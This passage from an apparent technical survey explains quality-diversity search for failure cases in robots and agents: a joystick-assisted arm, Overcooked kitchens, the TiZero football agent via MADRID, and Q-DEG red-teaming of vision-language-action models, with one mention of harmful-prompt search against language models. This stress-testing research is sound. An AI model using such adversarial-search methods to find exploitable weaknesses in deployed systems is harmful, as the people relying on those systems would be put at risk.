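$$\sqrt{5\times\frac{0.05^2}{3}}\approx 0.065\ \text{meters}$$

Deviation can range from 0 to about 11 centimeters, but roughly three-quarters of random users fall between 5 and 8. A deviation under 1 centimeter occurs about once in 19,000 draws, so a trial of 10,000 random scenarios will often contain no such user. Random users cluster even more strongly at the low end of the rationality scale, because a single stray waypoint is enough to make a user look irrational.

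Two of the descriptors, distance and path deviation, can be calculated from the scenario's nine numbers before anyone runs it. A tester could therefore spread the users evenly without evolution, by picking a deviation and then drawing five shifts that produce it. None of the three methods did this, so the lower two rows probably overstate how much MAP-Elites is needed for coverage, though spreading the users evenly would not have made the failures worse. Rationality, where MAP-Elites had its largest lead, depends on where the arm goes, so a tester cannot set it in advance.

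Fontaine and Nikolaidis added CMA-ME in a longer version of the study, *Evaluating Human–Robot Interaction Algorithms in Shared Autonomy via Quality Diversity Scenario Generation*. Both QD methods again beat random sampling and ordinary optimization.

### One bottle behind another

Much of the archives' content was unsurprising. The arm was quick when the bottles stood far apart and the user steered well. When the user steered erratically, the arm sometimes went to the wrong bottle and stayed there.

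But the arm also timed out with some users who steered almost perfectly. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed one of these elites, they saw two bottles, one close behind the other, with the user aiming for the far one. The arm approached the near bottle on its way and stopped there, although the user kept steering toward the far one.

They traced this to two features of the software. The first is the cost that the robot tries to minimize. As Javdani and colleagues define it, every moment that the hand spends at distance *d* from a bottle costs

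$$C(d)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } d>\delta\\ \alpha d/\delta & \text{if } d\le\delta\end{cases}$$

The cost is constant far from the bottle and, within the radius δ, shrinks to zero as the hand approaches. Javdani and colleagues chose this shape because people move fast over open space and slow down to line up the hand. The shape also makes the robot help less in the last few centimeters, so users can adjust the grasp themselves.

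The trouble is that the robot uses the same cost to guess what the user wants. It takes the probability of a joystick movement *u*, for a user who wants bottle *g*, to be

$$P(u\mid g)=\exp\big(V_g(x)-C_g(x,u)-V_g(x')\big)$$

Here *V*_g is the total remaining cost of reaching *g*, *x* is the hand's position, and *x′* is where the user's movement alone would take it. Suppose α is 1, δ is 10 centimeters, and the hand is 2 centimeters from the near bottle and 8 from the far one. If the user pushes so gently that *x′* is almost the same as *x*, the two *V* terms cancel and only the cost remains, which is 0.2 for the near bottle and 0.8 for the far one. Each update then multiplies the odds in favor of the near bottle by *e*^0.6, or about 1.8. The system runs at 50 updates a second, so the odds grow about 400-fold in a fifth of a second. Without the sloping part of the cost, both bottles would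 have a cost of 1 and the odds would not change.

The second feature is that the arm's velocity is the sum of the robot's own command and the user's. Once the robot is confident about the near bottle, its command points toward it. The simulated user pushes gently when a waypoint is close, so the robot's command can cancel the user's and stop the hand. By the formula above, the robot becomes even more confident when the hand hardly moves.

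Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed both parts of the explanation. When they removed the sloping part of the cost, the arm reached the right bottle, both here and in a scenario with an erratic user. With the cost unchanged, the arm came free when the simulated user pushed the joystick as hard as possible. A real person could therefore always reach the bottle eventually, but would have to push against the robot's assistance. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggested making δ proportional to the distance between the bottles, penalizing movements that lead the robot to assign one goal a very high probability, or allowing for users who change their minds. Nikolaidis later reported that the group had used these failures to refine the cost function.

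They also recreated some of the scenarios on a real arm, with a person at the joystick. This shows that the failures also happen outside the simulator, though not how often they would happen if the person could steer freely.

### What the descriptors left out

The distance descriptor records how far apart the bottles are but not how they are arranged. Scenarios with bottles 6 centimeters apart share a cell whether the bottles stand side by side or one behind the other, if the user deviates equally in both cases. An engineer could tell from the archive alone that the arm sometimes failed a nearly perfect user when the bottles were close together, but someone had to watch the replays to find out that the arrangement caused these failures. Since a cell keeps only its slowest scenario, the archive also can't show what share of the arrangements at a given distance would fail.

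The search could even have found a second kind of failure without recording it. Every time-out scores 10, the highest possible score, and a new candidate replaces a cell's elite only if it scores higher. Each cell therefore keeps the first time-out it receives, and the search discards any later one, even if it is of a different kind and however long the search runs.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose working in rounds. A tester starts with a reasonable set of descriptors, watches the failures, uses them to define new descriptors, and searches again. Here, the next descriptor would measure alignment, perhaps as the angle between the line joining the bottles and the direction of approach. The advice is sensible, but it depends on the important failure appearing in the first archive and on somebody replaying the right elite.

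### Blending the two commands

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also used the search to compare hindsight optimization with linear policy blending, a common alternative that takes a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's. They tested a version that gave the robot's command a weight of 0.6 and the user's 0.4. Earlier theoretical work had predicted that such averages could be unsafe near obstacles. If the robot steers left around an obstacle and the user steers right, both at full speed, the average sideways velocity is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the hand moves left at only a fifth of full speed and may hit the obstacle.

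This experiment had one bottle, with an obstacle between it and the arm. The search moved the bottle and the obstacle sideways and again shifted the user's five waypoints. Fontaine and Nikolaidis added a third descriptor to distance and deviation, which recorded whether the arm had hit the obstacle. They tested the algorithms with a single MAP-Elites run of 20,000 scenarios and a 15-second limit.

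The archive for blending reached 69 percent coverage, against 47 percent for hindsight optimization. Higher coverage is worse here because half of the cells were for collisions. Blending filled many of these, including some with nearly perfect users, because averaging the user's safe path with the robot's safe path could cause a collision. Hindsight optimization left the collision cells nearly empty, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the few exceptions to lags in the simulator. In the scenarios without a collision, blending took 7.95 seconds on average and hindsight optimization took 6.70. But under hindsight optimization, when the bottle stood exactly behind the obstacle, the arm sometimes alternated between reaching for the bottle and backing away until time ran out.

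The comparison favors hindsight optimization in two ways. With only one bottle on the table, the robot did not have to guess which bottle the user wanted. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also report that the robot's policy alone determined the arm's movement in this experiment, so a user could not push the arm into the obstacle. In the experiment with several bottles, the user's command had counted toward the movement. They note that a more aggressive kind of blending, which hands control to the robot once it is confident, would have behaved identically to hindsight optimization here. The result is good evidence against averaging two commands near an obstacle, but weaker evidence about which system is better overall.

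### Realistic kitchens and repeated runs

Fontaine and Nikolaidis acknowledged that their simulated user was only one of many possible models of a person. They suggested checking realism by asking people to tell generated scenarios from human-made ones, or by arranging real bottles as in the failures and seeing whether volunteers steer the arm as the simulated user did. Their scenarios were also deterministic, so one run was enough to score each one. When outcomes are random, a scenario can be kept in its cell because of one lucky run. The usual remedy is to run each scenario several times and average the results, which takes several times as much computation.

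*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) dealt with both issues in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. A robot and a simulated human share a kitchen and have to deliver two onion soups quickly. They carry onions to a pot one at a time, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and take the soup to a counter. The search varied only the kitchen's layout.

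With 150 tiles and eight kinds of object, there are about 10¹³⁵ possible layouts, and hardly any of them look like a kitchen. Fontaine and colleagues trained a neural network on 77 kitchens they had built by hand from the game's own levels, along with their mirror images. The network turned any list of 32 numbers into a new kitchen in a similar style, and CMA-ME searched over those numbers. Many of the resulting kitchens were unusable, for example because they had no pot. A second program repaired these with the set of changes that had the lowest total penalty, where deleting an object added 20 and moving it by one tile added 1. When the team searched over the tiles directly, the kitchens worked but had empty rooms and little of the symmetry that human designers use.

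They also took care that the quality score measured the robot's mistakes. A kitchen with a long walk between the onions and the pot slows down any team, and blaming the robot for it would be unfair. So they ran each kitchen with two robots, one that knew what the human was about to do and one that had to guess, and scored the kitchen by the difference in team performance:

$$f=F_{\text{knows}}-F_{\text{guesses}}$$

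The firm with the patrol robot could do the same. On a foggy night, a robot that already knew the intruder's position might do little or no better than one that had to find the intruder on camera, which would show that detection was not the problem.

This search turned up two informative failures, one exposing a gap in the model of the human and the other a fault in the robot. In the first, the human picked up a spare onion just as the robot put the last onion in the pot. The human had no rule for this case and stood waiting at the pot, blocking the robot's way. In the second, which happened in a different kitchen, the two got stuck in a narrow corridor. A built-in rule then made both of them move at random, and the robot wrongly interpreted the human's random step backward as a wish to fetch an onion, so it didn't make room.

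Because of those random moves, the same kitchen could produce different results, so Fontaine and colleagues ran each one 50 times and used the median. An average could have misled them. If the robot did all the work in half the runs and none in the other half, the average would put the kitchen among those where the two shared the work equally. Even with the median, results shifted when they ran the finished archives again, so a kitchen's cell in such an archive describes its results only approximately. In the archive of failures, kitchens' old and new positions on the difference in soups delivered had a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean that the order had not changed. The correlation fell to 0.50 with a human who acted at random a tenth of the time, and to 0.11 with one who did so half the time.

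Twenty-seven volunteers played online with the simulated robot in 12 of the kitchens, to test whether the differences carried over to real people. The volunteers and the robot divided the work unevenly in the same kitchens as the simulated pair had, on two of the three measures, and both partners again stayed busy in the kitchens where they had in simulation. The kitchens where the simulated pair had got stuck caused no more trouble than the others, because the volunteers stepped aside. The simulated human was less adaptable than a person, which made some failures look more serious than they were. A real joystick user would free the arm for much the same reason that the volunteers avoided getting stuck.

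CMA-ME had a modest advantage over random sampling in this study. Both methods drew kitchens from the trained network and used the repair program. After 10,000 kitchens in a single run, CMA-ME had filled 624 cells and random sampling 563, and the difference persisted across five runs of each method. The gap was wider after 50,000 kitchens. The additional kitchens that CMA-ME found mostly had narrow corridors and dead ends, where coordination is hardest.

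### Predicting results to save simulation

A simple game is fast enough to run fifty times per scenario. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used a task that took a couple of minutes to evaluate once. In this task, a person sticks labels on three packages while a robot arm stamps them. They can't work on the same package at once, so the robot guesses which package the person is heading for and goes to a different one.

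To save time, Bhatt and colleagues trained a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts a scenario's quality score and descriptors without simulating it. The network first predicts which parts of the workspace the person and the robot will pass through, then uses that to predict the score and descriptors. A QD search runs on these predictions and fills a provisional archive. The simulator then tests a selection of these scenarios, the true results go into the real archive, and the network trains on them before the next round. If the network wrongly predicts a severe failure, the search favors that scenario, simulating it reveals the error, and the network trains on the correct result. Nikolaidis adds that emptying the provisional archive after each round helps, because a retrained network tends to fill different cells.

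Bhatt and colleagues compared two versions of this method with three searches that simulated every scenario they considered. One version also used the network's gradients, which show the effect of each parameter. A simulator usually can't provide this information. The table gives QD-scores after 10,000 simulated scenarios.

| Method | Joystick arm | Packages: distance and wrong guesses | Packages: robot's path and waiting time |
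|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| Surrogate without gradients | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

For the joystick arm, the surrogates came close to the maximum of 25,000, which would mean a time-out in every cell. In the last column, they were not significantly better than MAP-Elites. Bhatt and colleagues explain that moving the packages slightly is enough to change the length of the robot's path, so random mutation works well there.

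CMA-MAE also handles time-outs better than CMA-ME. When every scenario in a region scores the same, CMA-ME cannot improve on them once the cells are full. Nikolaidis explains that in CMA-MAE, a cell's threshold rises each time the search visits it, so the search moves toward cells it has visited less often.

Only 2 to 4 percent of scenarios landed in the exact cell that the surrogate network predicted, and the average miss was 6 to 12 cells. These errors did little harm, because scenarios that the network spreads across the archive still end up well spread even if each one is somewhat misplaced.

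The surrogate methods saved wall-clock time only on the package task. With the joystick arm, where a run lasts seconds, training and querying the network took more time than it saved.

When Bhatt and colleagues let the search control the person's speed and rationality as well as the positions of the packages, the surrogate lost its advantage over CMA-MAE. Its QD-score was 120,790, against 120,687 for CMA-MAE, and the version with gradients did worse than both. They suspect that changes in a person's behavior alter the outcome more than changes in the layout do, which makes the outcome harder to predict. A surrogate might therefore help less in tests with an intruder in a warehouse yard or an opponent in a game, where nearly everything that varies is the adversary's behavior.

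### Reading the better archives

In the MAP-Elites archives, the joystick arm had looked safe when the bottles stood far apart and the user steered almost perfectly. Bhatt and colleagues found failures in that region with both surrogate methods, which are stronger searches. A cell with a low score may therefore mean only that the search was too weak to find the failure. Nikolaidis describes an archive from the improved method in which the arm never times out once the objects are more than a certain distance apart, however badly the user steers. That is more useful than a list of failures, but a better search could still find timeouts beyond that distance.

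For the package task, Bhatt and colleagues chose descriptors that depended on what happened during the run. One was the highest probability that the robot ever gave to a wrong guess, which separates delays caused by wrong guesses from other delays. In one slow scenario, this probability never rose above 0.3. The robot had guessed correctly, but its straight path between two parts of the table brought the arm close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, so it had to stop and plan a new route. In another scenario, the probability reached 0.9, but the mistake hardly affected the total time. Someone who looked only at completion times might have tried to improve the guessing in the first case and missed a serious misjudgment in the second.

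They recreated these two scenarios and two others on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated movements. They claimed only that the failures occur if people act in that way. A study with people acting freely would need very many participants because the failures are rare. The search also revealed faults in the test itself. Some packages that the real arm could reach were out of reach in simulation because of small errors in the file describing the robot's body, which they corrected.

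The hardest remaining problem is modeling the person. Nikolaidis gives the example of a robot that helps to steam vegetables. The user is supposed to empty the boiling water from the pot, but gets distracted and forgets. The robot picks up the full pot, stretches toward a distant stove, reaches the limit of its strength and drops it. Searching over sideways joystick shifts or walking speeds would never produce this accident, because the simulated person has to be able to forget. Nikolaidis proposes learning compact models of human behavior from data and searching over those, much as the kitchen study searched over a network's 32 numbers. The same group has since searched for failures of robot foundation models. More detailed people and scenes also require more parameters, and the running time of CMA-ES grows with the square of the number of parameters. Variants that need less computation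 have come close to the full method's performance on many problems.

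## Finding tactical mistakes in a champion football agent

Testers of a game-playing agent don't have to model a person, because the agent normally runs in a simulator against other programs. But an agent that wins nearly all its matches gives them few defeats to study. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes in such an agent, the football team TiZero, by starting play from unusual positions. Their method, MADRID, is a QD search over the starting positions of the players and the ball.

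### The agent under test

TiZero plays Google Research Football, an open-source simulator with 11 players a side, an offside rule, and yellow and red cards. TiZero controls a team's ten outfield players, and a simple program controls the goalkeeper. Each outfield player uses a copy of the same neural network and chooses separately among 19 actions, such as passing, shooting and sprinting. A match lasts five minutes, or 3,000 steps.

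Goals are so rare that an untrained team would learn very little from full matches. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore began training with the players and the ball close to the opponent's goal, and moved them farther away over ten levels of difficulty. The agent then played against earlier versions of itself, favoring those that were hardest to beat. In one phase, a version that it beat with probability *p* was chosen with probability proportional to (1 − *p*)², so a version it beat half the time was chosen 25 times as often as one it beat nine times in ten.

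Training TiZero took 45 days on 800 processors and two GPUs. It won 85 percent of its evaluation matches and lost 6.5 percent, while the next best system won 54 percent. In October 2022, TiZero ranked first on a public leaderboard.

Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that such training leaves weaknesses. Players that share a network can come to rely on their teammates behaving exactly as they did in training, and a team can specialize too much in beating the opponents it has faced.

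### Regret as a quality score

Scoring quality by the number of goals TiZero concedes would fill the archive with positions that no team could defend, such as an opposing striker about to tap the ball into the net. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in programs that generate mazes for training an agent, where a generator rewarded for the agent's failures walls off the maze's goal.

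To solve this, they rewarded the generator for regret, the difference between what a second agent achieves in the maze and what the first one does. Neither agent can solve a walled-off maze, so its regret is zero. Fontaine and colleagues measured a similar difference in their kitchens, between a robot that had to guess and one that already knew.

The filter can remove a large share of failures. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) sorted crashes of simulated driving programs and found that changing the program under test could have avoided only about half of them.

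MADRID compares TiZero with a *reference policy*, another agent that takes over the same team in the same position. The regret of a starting position θ is

$$\text{regret}(\theta)=V_\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V_\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

where π_T is TiZero and π_R is the reference policy. *V*_θ(*A*, *B*) is the result for *A* when it plays against *B* from that position: 1 if *A* scores, −1 if *B* scores, and 0 if nobody does. Play stops at the first goal. TiZero is the opponent in both games, so only the team being compared changes.

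| What happens from the same position | Reference | TiZero | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent scores whoever is defending | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Either team would score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The reference scores, and the goalkeeper stops TiZero's shot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The reference keeps the ball out, and TiZero concedes | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| The reference scores, and TiZero concedes | 1 | −1 | 2 |

True regret would compare TiZero with a perfect player, but none is available. A reference policy can do no better on average than a perfect player, so the measured gap between the reference and TiZero is a lower bound on true regret. If TiZero misses a chance that every reference also misses, the measured regret is zero even though a better team would have scored. A reference that is weak overall can still be useful if it does better than TiZero in one position.

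Some other estimates of regret are less dependable. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined the estimates that training methods use to choose environments and found that these estimates tracked the agent's success rate instead of its regret. MADRID should be less prone to this error because both policies actually play the position.

MADRID measures regret against one reference at a time. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, use the best of several references in each scenario, which brings the estimate closer to the true regret. They tested programs that manage internet traffic, and searched with a learning agent instead of MAP-Elites. They also proved a limit on how far the search can fall short:

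$$\max_e R(e)-R(\tilde e)\le \varepsilon+\delta$$

*R*(ẽ) is the true regret of the scenario the search returned, and the maximum is over all the scenarios it was allowed to consider. The search's shortfall is at most ε, and the best reference falls short of perfect play by at most δ in any scenario. A tester rarely knows ε or δ, but the formula shows that a longer search cannot make up for poor references.

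### Setting up the search

Each scenario in MADRID consists of 42 numbers, two coordinates for each of the 20 outfield players and the ball. The goalkeepers always start near their goals. The descriptor is the ball's starting position, which falls into one of 160 cells covering the field. The archive repeats these cells for each of 51 reference policies, making 8,160 cells in all. Forty-eight of the reference policies are versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the other three are the simulator's easy, medium and hard scripted bots.

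The search began with random positions, then used CMA-ME to move the players and the ball. A rollout lasted at most 128 steps, or about 13 seconds of a five-minute match. The same shot can go in one time and miss the next, so Samvelyan and colleagues played every position four times and averaged the regret. They repeated the search with three random seeds. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days.

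The researchers compared MADRID with two simpler methods that drew positions at random. One kept the best position in each cell but didn't build on earlier finds, and the other kept no archive.

### What the search found

The average regret on purely random positions was slightly below zero, so TiZero usually played them at least as well as the references did. The random search with an archive did about as well as MADRID at first but then fell behind. Both selected positions by regret, so the later gap is evidence that altering previously found positions helped. Samvelyan and colleagues did not test an optimizer that searches only for the single worst position, so their results don't show how many mistakes such a search would have missed.

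In about 90 percent of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70 percent of the time, and in most of the other games neither side scored. As references, later versions of TiZero exposed larger performance gaps than earlier ones, and the scripted bots did about as well as versions from the middle of training.

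With one late version as the reference, the search found high-regret positions all over the field. Regret was usually higher when the ball started near the goal the reference was attacking. One position in this archive had a regret of 1.75, so the differences over four repetitions must have added up to 7 out of a possible 8. The reference therefore scored nearly every time, and TiZero conceded nearly every time when it controlled the same team.

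Four repetitions are not many when the search selects for the highest averages. If the reference and TiZero each score half the time from some position, and otherwise nobody scores, the true regret is zero. But a single comparison gives a regret of 1 with probability ¼, and all four do so with probability 1/256. A search through thousands of positions will probably find some of these lucky results, and the archive will keep them until something scores higher. Samvelyan and colleagues do not report replaying the finished archives, so both percentages may be somewhat too high. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the result, though, given how often the references scored.

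### Eleven kinds of mistake

Samvelyan and colleagues watched replays of the highest-scoring positions and described 11 kinds of mistake. Most involved wasted attacks:

- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, while the reference kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored.
- It shot from a narrow angle, where the goalkeeper blocked the ball. References often moved toward the center first.
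- It shot while sprinting and missed easy chances. References stopped sprinting before they shot.
- It ran at the goal and shot when a teammate was better placed.
- It waited so long before shooting that a defender or the goalkeeper took the ball.
- It turned away from a loose ball that it could have reached before the goalkeeper.

Other mistakes were defensive. In one position, three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball and scored. TiZero's defenders usually try to block an attacker's path instead of tackling, and they sprint all the time, so a slow dribble gets past them. In another position, a defender took a poor path and left the attacker room to shoot.

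The remaining three behaviors are harder to explain as tactics. TiZero sometimes shot into its own goal. A player with the ball sometimes ran back and forth in the same place. In several positions, a lone attacker had the ball near the opponent's goal while the rest of the team ran back toward their own.

People identified these categories by watching videos, and Samvelyan and colleagues do not report how often each mistake occurred. The categories also overlap. Constant sprinting contributes to both the missed shots and the failure against a slow opponent, so correcting it might fix both problems.

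As with the joystick arm, the descriptor could not have separated the mistakes by itself. It records only where the ball starts, so the same mistake can fill dozens of cells, and two different mistakes may compete for one cell unless different references expose them. The number of passes or the attacker's speed would probably have sorted the archive more usefully.

TiZero can evidently respond to the offside rule in some situations. Each player's 268 input numbers include flags for teammates who may be offside. Lin and colleagues also show TiZero's defenders moving up in a line to catch an opponent offside, and a forward timing a run to stay onside. The offside passes may therefore come from positions unlike those TiZero trained on, though Samvelyan and colleagues conclude from them that it lacks a deep understanding of the rules.

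### Would these positions come up in a match?

Samvelyan and colleagues placed the players and the ball at random over most of the field before the search began to move them. They do not report whether any of the positions the search found occur in ordinary matches. Real teams keep a formation, which 20 randomly placed players will rarely resemble.

This may have affected the offside results in particular. A player in the opponents' half is offside if they are closer to the opponents' goal line than both the ball and every opponent except the goalkeeper. If the 20 outfield players and the ball are placed at random, an attacker is closest to that goal line with probability 10/21, so almost half of random positions start with an attacker offside. In a match, forwards usually try to stay onside, so the search may have found offside passes partly because so many of its starting positions had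 offside players.

The starting positions also leave out how the play developed. TiZero's network has a memory of the match so far, which is presumably empty at the start of a rollout. A player who reached the same position in a match would have seen the others move into place. The 48 earlier versions use the same kind of network and presumably had the same disadvantage, so the missing history cannot fully explain why they did better.

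Positions that never occur in ordinary matches can still reveal faults that do. TiZero sprints constantly wherever the players stand, so its trouble with slow opponents probably carries over to ordinary matches. It is less clear whether the own goals and aimless running do, since they may depend on unusual arrangements of players.

Testers could record the positions from many ordinary matches, then discard any position the search finds that is too far from all of them. Hè and colleagues instead restrict the search from the start, for example by limiting how much data the network may lose and how fast its capacity may change. In football, testers might limit how far each player can stray from a formation. The drawback of such filters is that a position that is rare against ordinary opponents may be common against one that has learned to steer play toward it.

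The most convincing test would require an opponent to reach the position from the kickoff. Samvelyan and colleagues mention an attack of this kind on KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go. Other researchers trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games, although human amateurs beat those opponents easily. The trained opponents had to reach every position they exploited through play.

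### Fixed opponents

MADRID kept each reference opponent's policy fixed and searched for positions that suited it. If none of the 51 reference policies uses a certain tactic, MADRID cannot reveal that TiZero is vulnerable to it.

The references were also less varied than their number suggests, since 48 of them came from one training run. These may share weaknesses with the final TiZero, and regret cannot reveal a mistake that every reference also makes. The three scripted bots added variety by consistently passing to better-placed teammates, and the mistake they exposed most often was TiZero's delay before shooting. Even the hard bot won only 16 percent of its matches in the evaluation by Lin and colleagues. Later versions of TiZero revealed larger gaps, but a few unrelated agents might have revealed more kinds of mistake than another dozen saved versions.

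Methods such as GAME avoid this limit by evolving the opponents. Testers can also train an adversary against the finished agent, but in cooperative games the adversary may learn to sabotage the shared task, and a tester learns little from that. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a training method that prevents this sabotage and still finds weaknesses in already trained agents.

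### Training on the mistakes

Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero for future work. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes the experiment again but adds no retraining, and nobody else seems to have tried it. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) still calls TiZero a state-of-the-art method and builds on it. The thesis does report that training language models on harmful prompts found by a similar search made them more resistant to new attacks without reducing their general abilities.

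The best evidence from games comes from *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained board-game programs by restarting practice games from positions the programs had misjudged. It defines "regret" as the average squared difference between the program's evaluations from a position onward and the final result, so it needs no reference policy. With this method, a strong program for a small version of Go raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3 to 78.2 percent. Neither ordinary training nor restarting from stored positions chosen without using regret improved the program. The positions came from the program's own games or from moves it considered during them, so all were reachable by legal play.

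Results in a card game were less consistent. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) compared starting practice games from the beginning, from stored situations chosen about evenly, and mostly from situations where the agent tended to fail. With one character, the agent won 10.55 percent of test games when trained mostly on those failures, and 6.97 percent with each of the other methods. With another character, it won between 5.2 and 5.6 percent with all three methods.

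Retraining can also make a program worse at tasks it already handled well. Hè and colleagues tested Sage, a learned program that decides how fast a computer should send data. On a fast connection with occasional data loss, Sage sent 94 percent less data than BBR, an older, hand-designed program. Further training on difficult cases closed only part of this gap and made Sage worse on normal traffic, because the same neural network weights handle both.

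They left the network unchanged and added simple rules that adjust Sage's output only in conditions where it goes wrong. They identified those conditions, and the direction in which to correct Sage, by comparing its decisions with those of the better reference. Across Sage and two other programs, the first set of rules removed 79 to 85 percent of the performance gap without harming normal operation. They then searched for failures in the programs with these rules added and used those failures to improve the rules.

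Some of TiZero's mistakes might suit this approach. TiZero already has rules that block certain actions, such as a sliding tackle when a teammate has the ball, so a rule against passing to a teammate flagged as offside would be easy to add. A rule for a defender who takes a poor path would be harder to write, because the mistake may build up over many steps that each look reasonable.

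## Finding and repairing failures of robot foundation models

Nobody seems to have retrained TiZero on the mistakes that MADRID found, but researchers have tried this with robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", into robot movements. Developers train it on large collections of recorded demonstrations so that one model can carry out many tasks.

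VLAs often fail after small changes to a scene, such as a moved bowl or a different camera angle. An earlier test program, *Eva-VLA* (2025), rotated objects, changed the lighting and placed disruptive patches in view. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-DEG, a method that uses a QD search to find many different scenes in which a model fails, then trains the model on its successful runs in those scenes.

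### Changing the scene

Zhao and colleagues used LIBERO-Spatial, a standard set of ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up and moves an object. For each task, the search controls 25 numbers that set the object positions, camera, lighting and colors. As in the kitchen study, the adversary is the robot's surroundings.

Some changes to the scene make the instruction wrong. If the search moves the bowl to the far side of the table, there is no longer a bowl next to the plate, so failing to find one isn't an error by the robot. Q-DEG repairs such scenes to match the instruction before running them.

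Q-DEG sorts the scenes by the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network as it processes a scene. If testers sorted by a few of each scene's 25 numbers, they would have to guess which ones affect the model. Zhao and colleagues took the activations from near the end of each network, just before it produces a movement. This gave between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers per scene, depending on the model, which is far too many for a grid. They reduced these to two with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of samples varies most. The two directions accounted for about half of the variation.

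Two scenes then share a cell if the model responds to them similarly, even if they look quite different to a person. This suits the purpose, but it requires access to the model's internals, which the buyer of a finished robot may not have. The cells are also specific to one model, so a tester can't compare two models cell by cell, or the same model before and after retraining, unless one fixed network sorts all the scenes.

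### Scores from four rollouts

Running a VLA is slow, so Q-DEG runs each scene only four times. The measured failure rate can therefore only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and luck has a large effect on it. A model with a true failure rate of 30 percent in a scene has about an 8 percent chance of failing exactly three of the four runs.

Q-DEG limits the damage by searching with CMA-MAE, which *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) introduced and which measures each score against its cell's slowly rising threshold. When a score *f* beats the threshold *t*, the threshold moves as follows:

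$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha f$$

Q-DEG sets the step size α to 0.1. Suppose the threshold starts at 0 and the first scene in a cell gets a lucky score of 0.75. The next scene in that cell fails half the time and scores 0.5. CMA-ME would compare it with the lucky score, count it as 0.25 worse, and turn the search away from a real weakness. In CMA-MAE, the lucky score has raised the threshold only to 0.075, so the second scene counts as an improvement of 0.425.

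The threshold also helps with ties, as it did with the joystick arm's time-outs. Ties are common here because so few scores are possible. After ten scores of 0.75 in one cell, the threshold is 0.49, so an eleventh counts as an improvement of only 0.26, while the same score in an empty cell would count as 0.75.

None of this removes the lucky scene from the archive. A program has to record the best solutions separately from the thresholds, as *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) explains, and the lucky scene will still be the best in its cell. The step size seems to matter little. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) tried values from 0.02 to 1 in a version of the algorithm that optimizes for several goals at once, and found that exploration suffered mainly near the extremes.

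### Throwing out hopeless scenes

A search that rewards failure will also find scenes in which no robot could succeed, for example because the bowl is out of reach. MADRID filtered out hopeless football positions by measuring regret, which requires a second player. Q-DEG uses a simpler rule and gives a scene a score of zero if all four runs fail. A single success shows that the task is possible and gives the model something to learn from, since the later retraining uses only successful runs.

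The rule removes many possible scenes along with the impossible ones. If a model fails in a scene with probability *p*, all four runs fail with probability *p*⁴. Those runs would have contributed a score of 1 and now contribute 0, so the scene's average score falls from *p* to

$$\mathbb{E}[f]=p-p^4$$

| True failure rate | Chance that the rule discards the scene | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.25 |
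| 0.50 | 6% | 0.44 |
| 0.63 | 16% | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 32% | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 66% | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 0.03 |

The average score is highest when the model fails 63 percent of the time. A scene where the model fails 90 percent of the time scores about the same on average as one where it fails 25 percent of the time, and the search discards the 90 percent scene about two-thirds of the time. Doubling the runs to eight per scene would reduce that discard rate to 43 percent, but the same budget would cover half as many scenes.

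This rule is reasonable for retraining, because the robot can learn little from a scene in which it almost never succeeds. It is less suitable for a tester who wants to know where the robot is dangerous, since it is most likely to discard the scenes in which the robot fails most reliably. That tester could instead keep every scene with four failures and check whether another model, or a person controlling the arm, can do the task.

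### What the search found

Zhao and colleagues tested three models, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, all of which succeeded in at least 96 percent of runs on the unaltered tasks. They compared Q-DEG with CMA-ES, which searched only for high failure rates, and with a random method that made small changes to the default scene. They gave each method 3,200 rollouts per model, enough for 800 scenes, and ran every search three times. A scene counted as usable if the model failed at least once and succeeded at least once.

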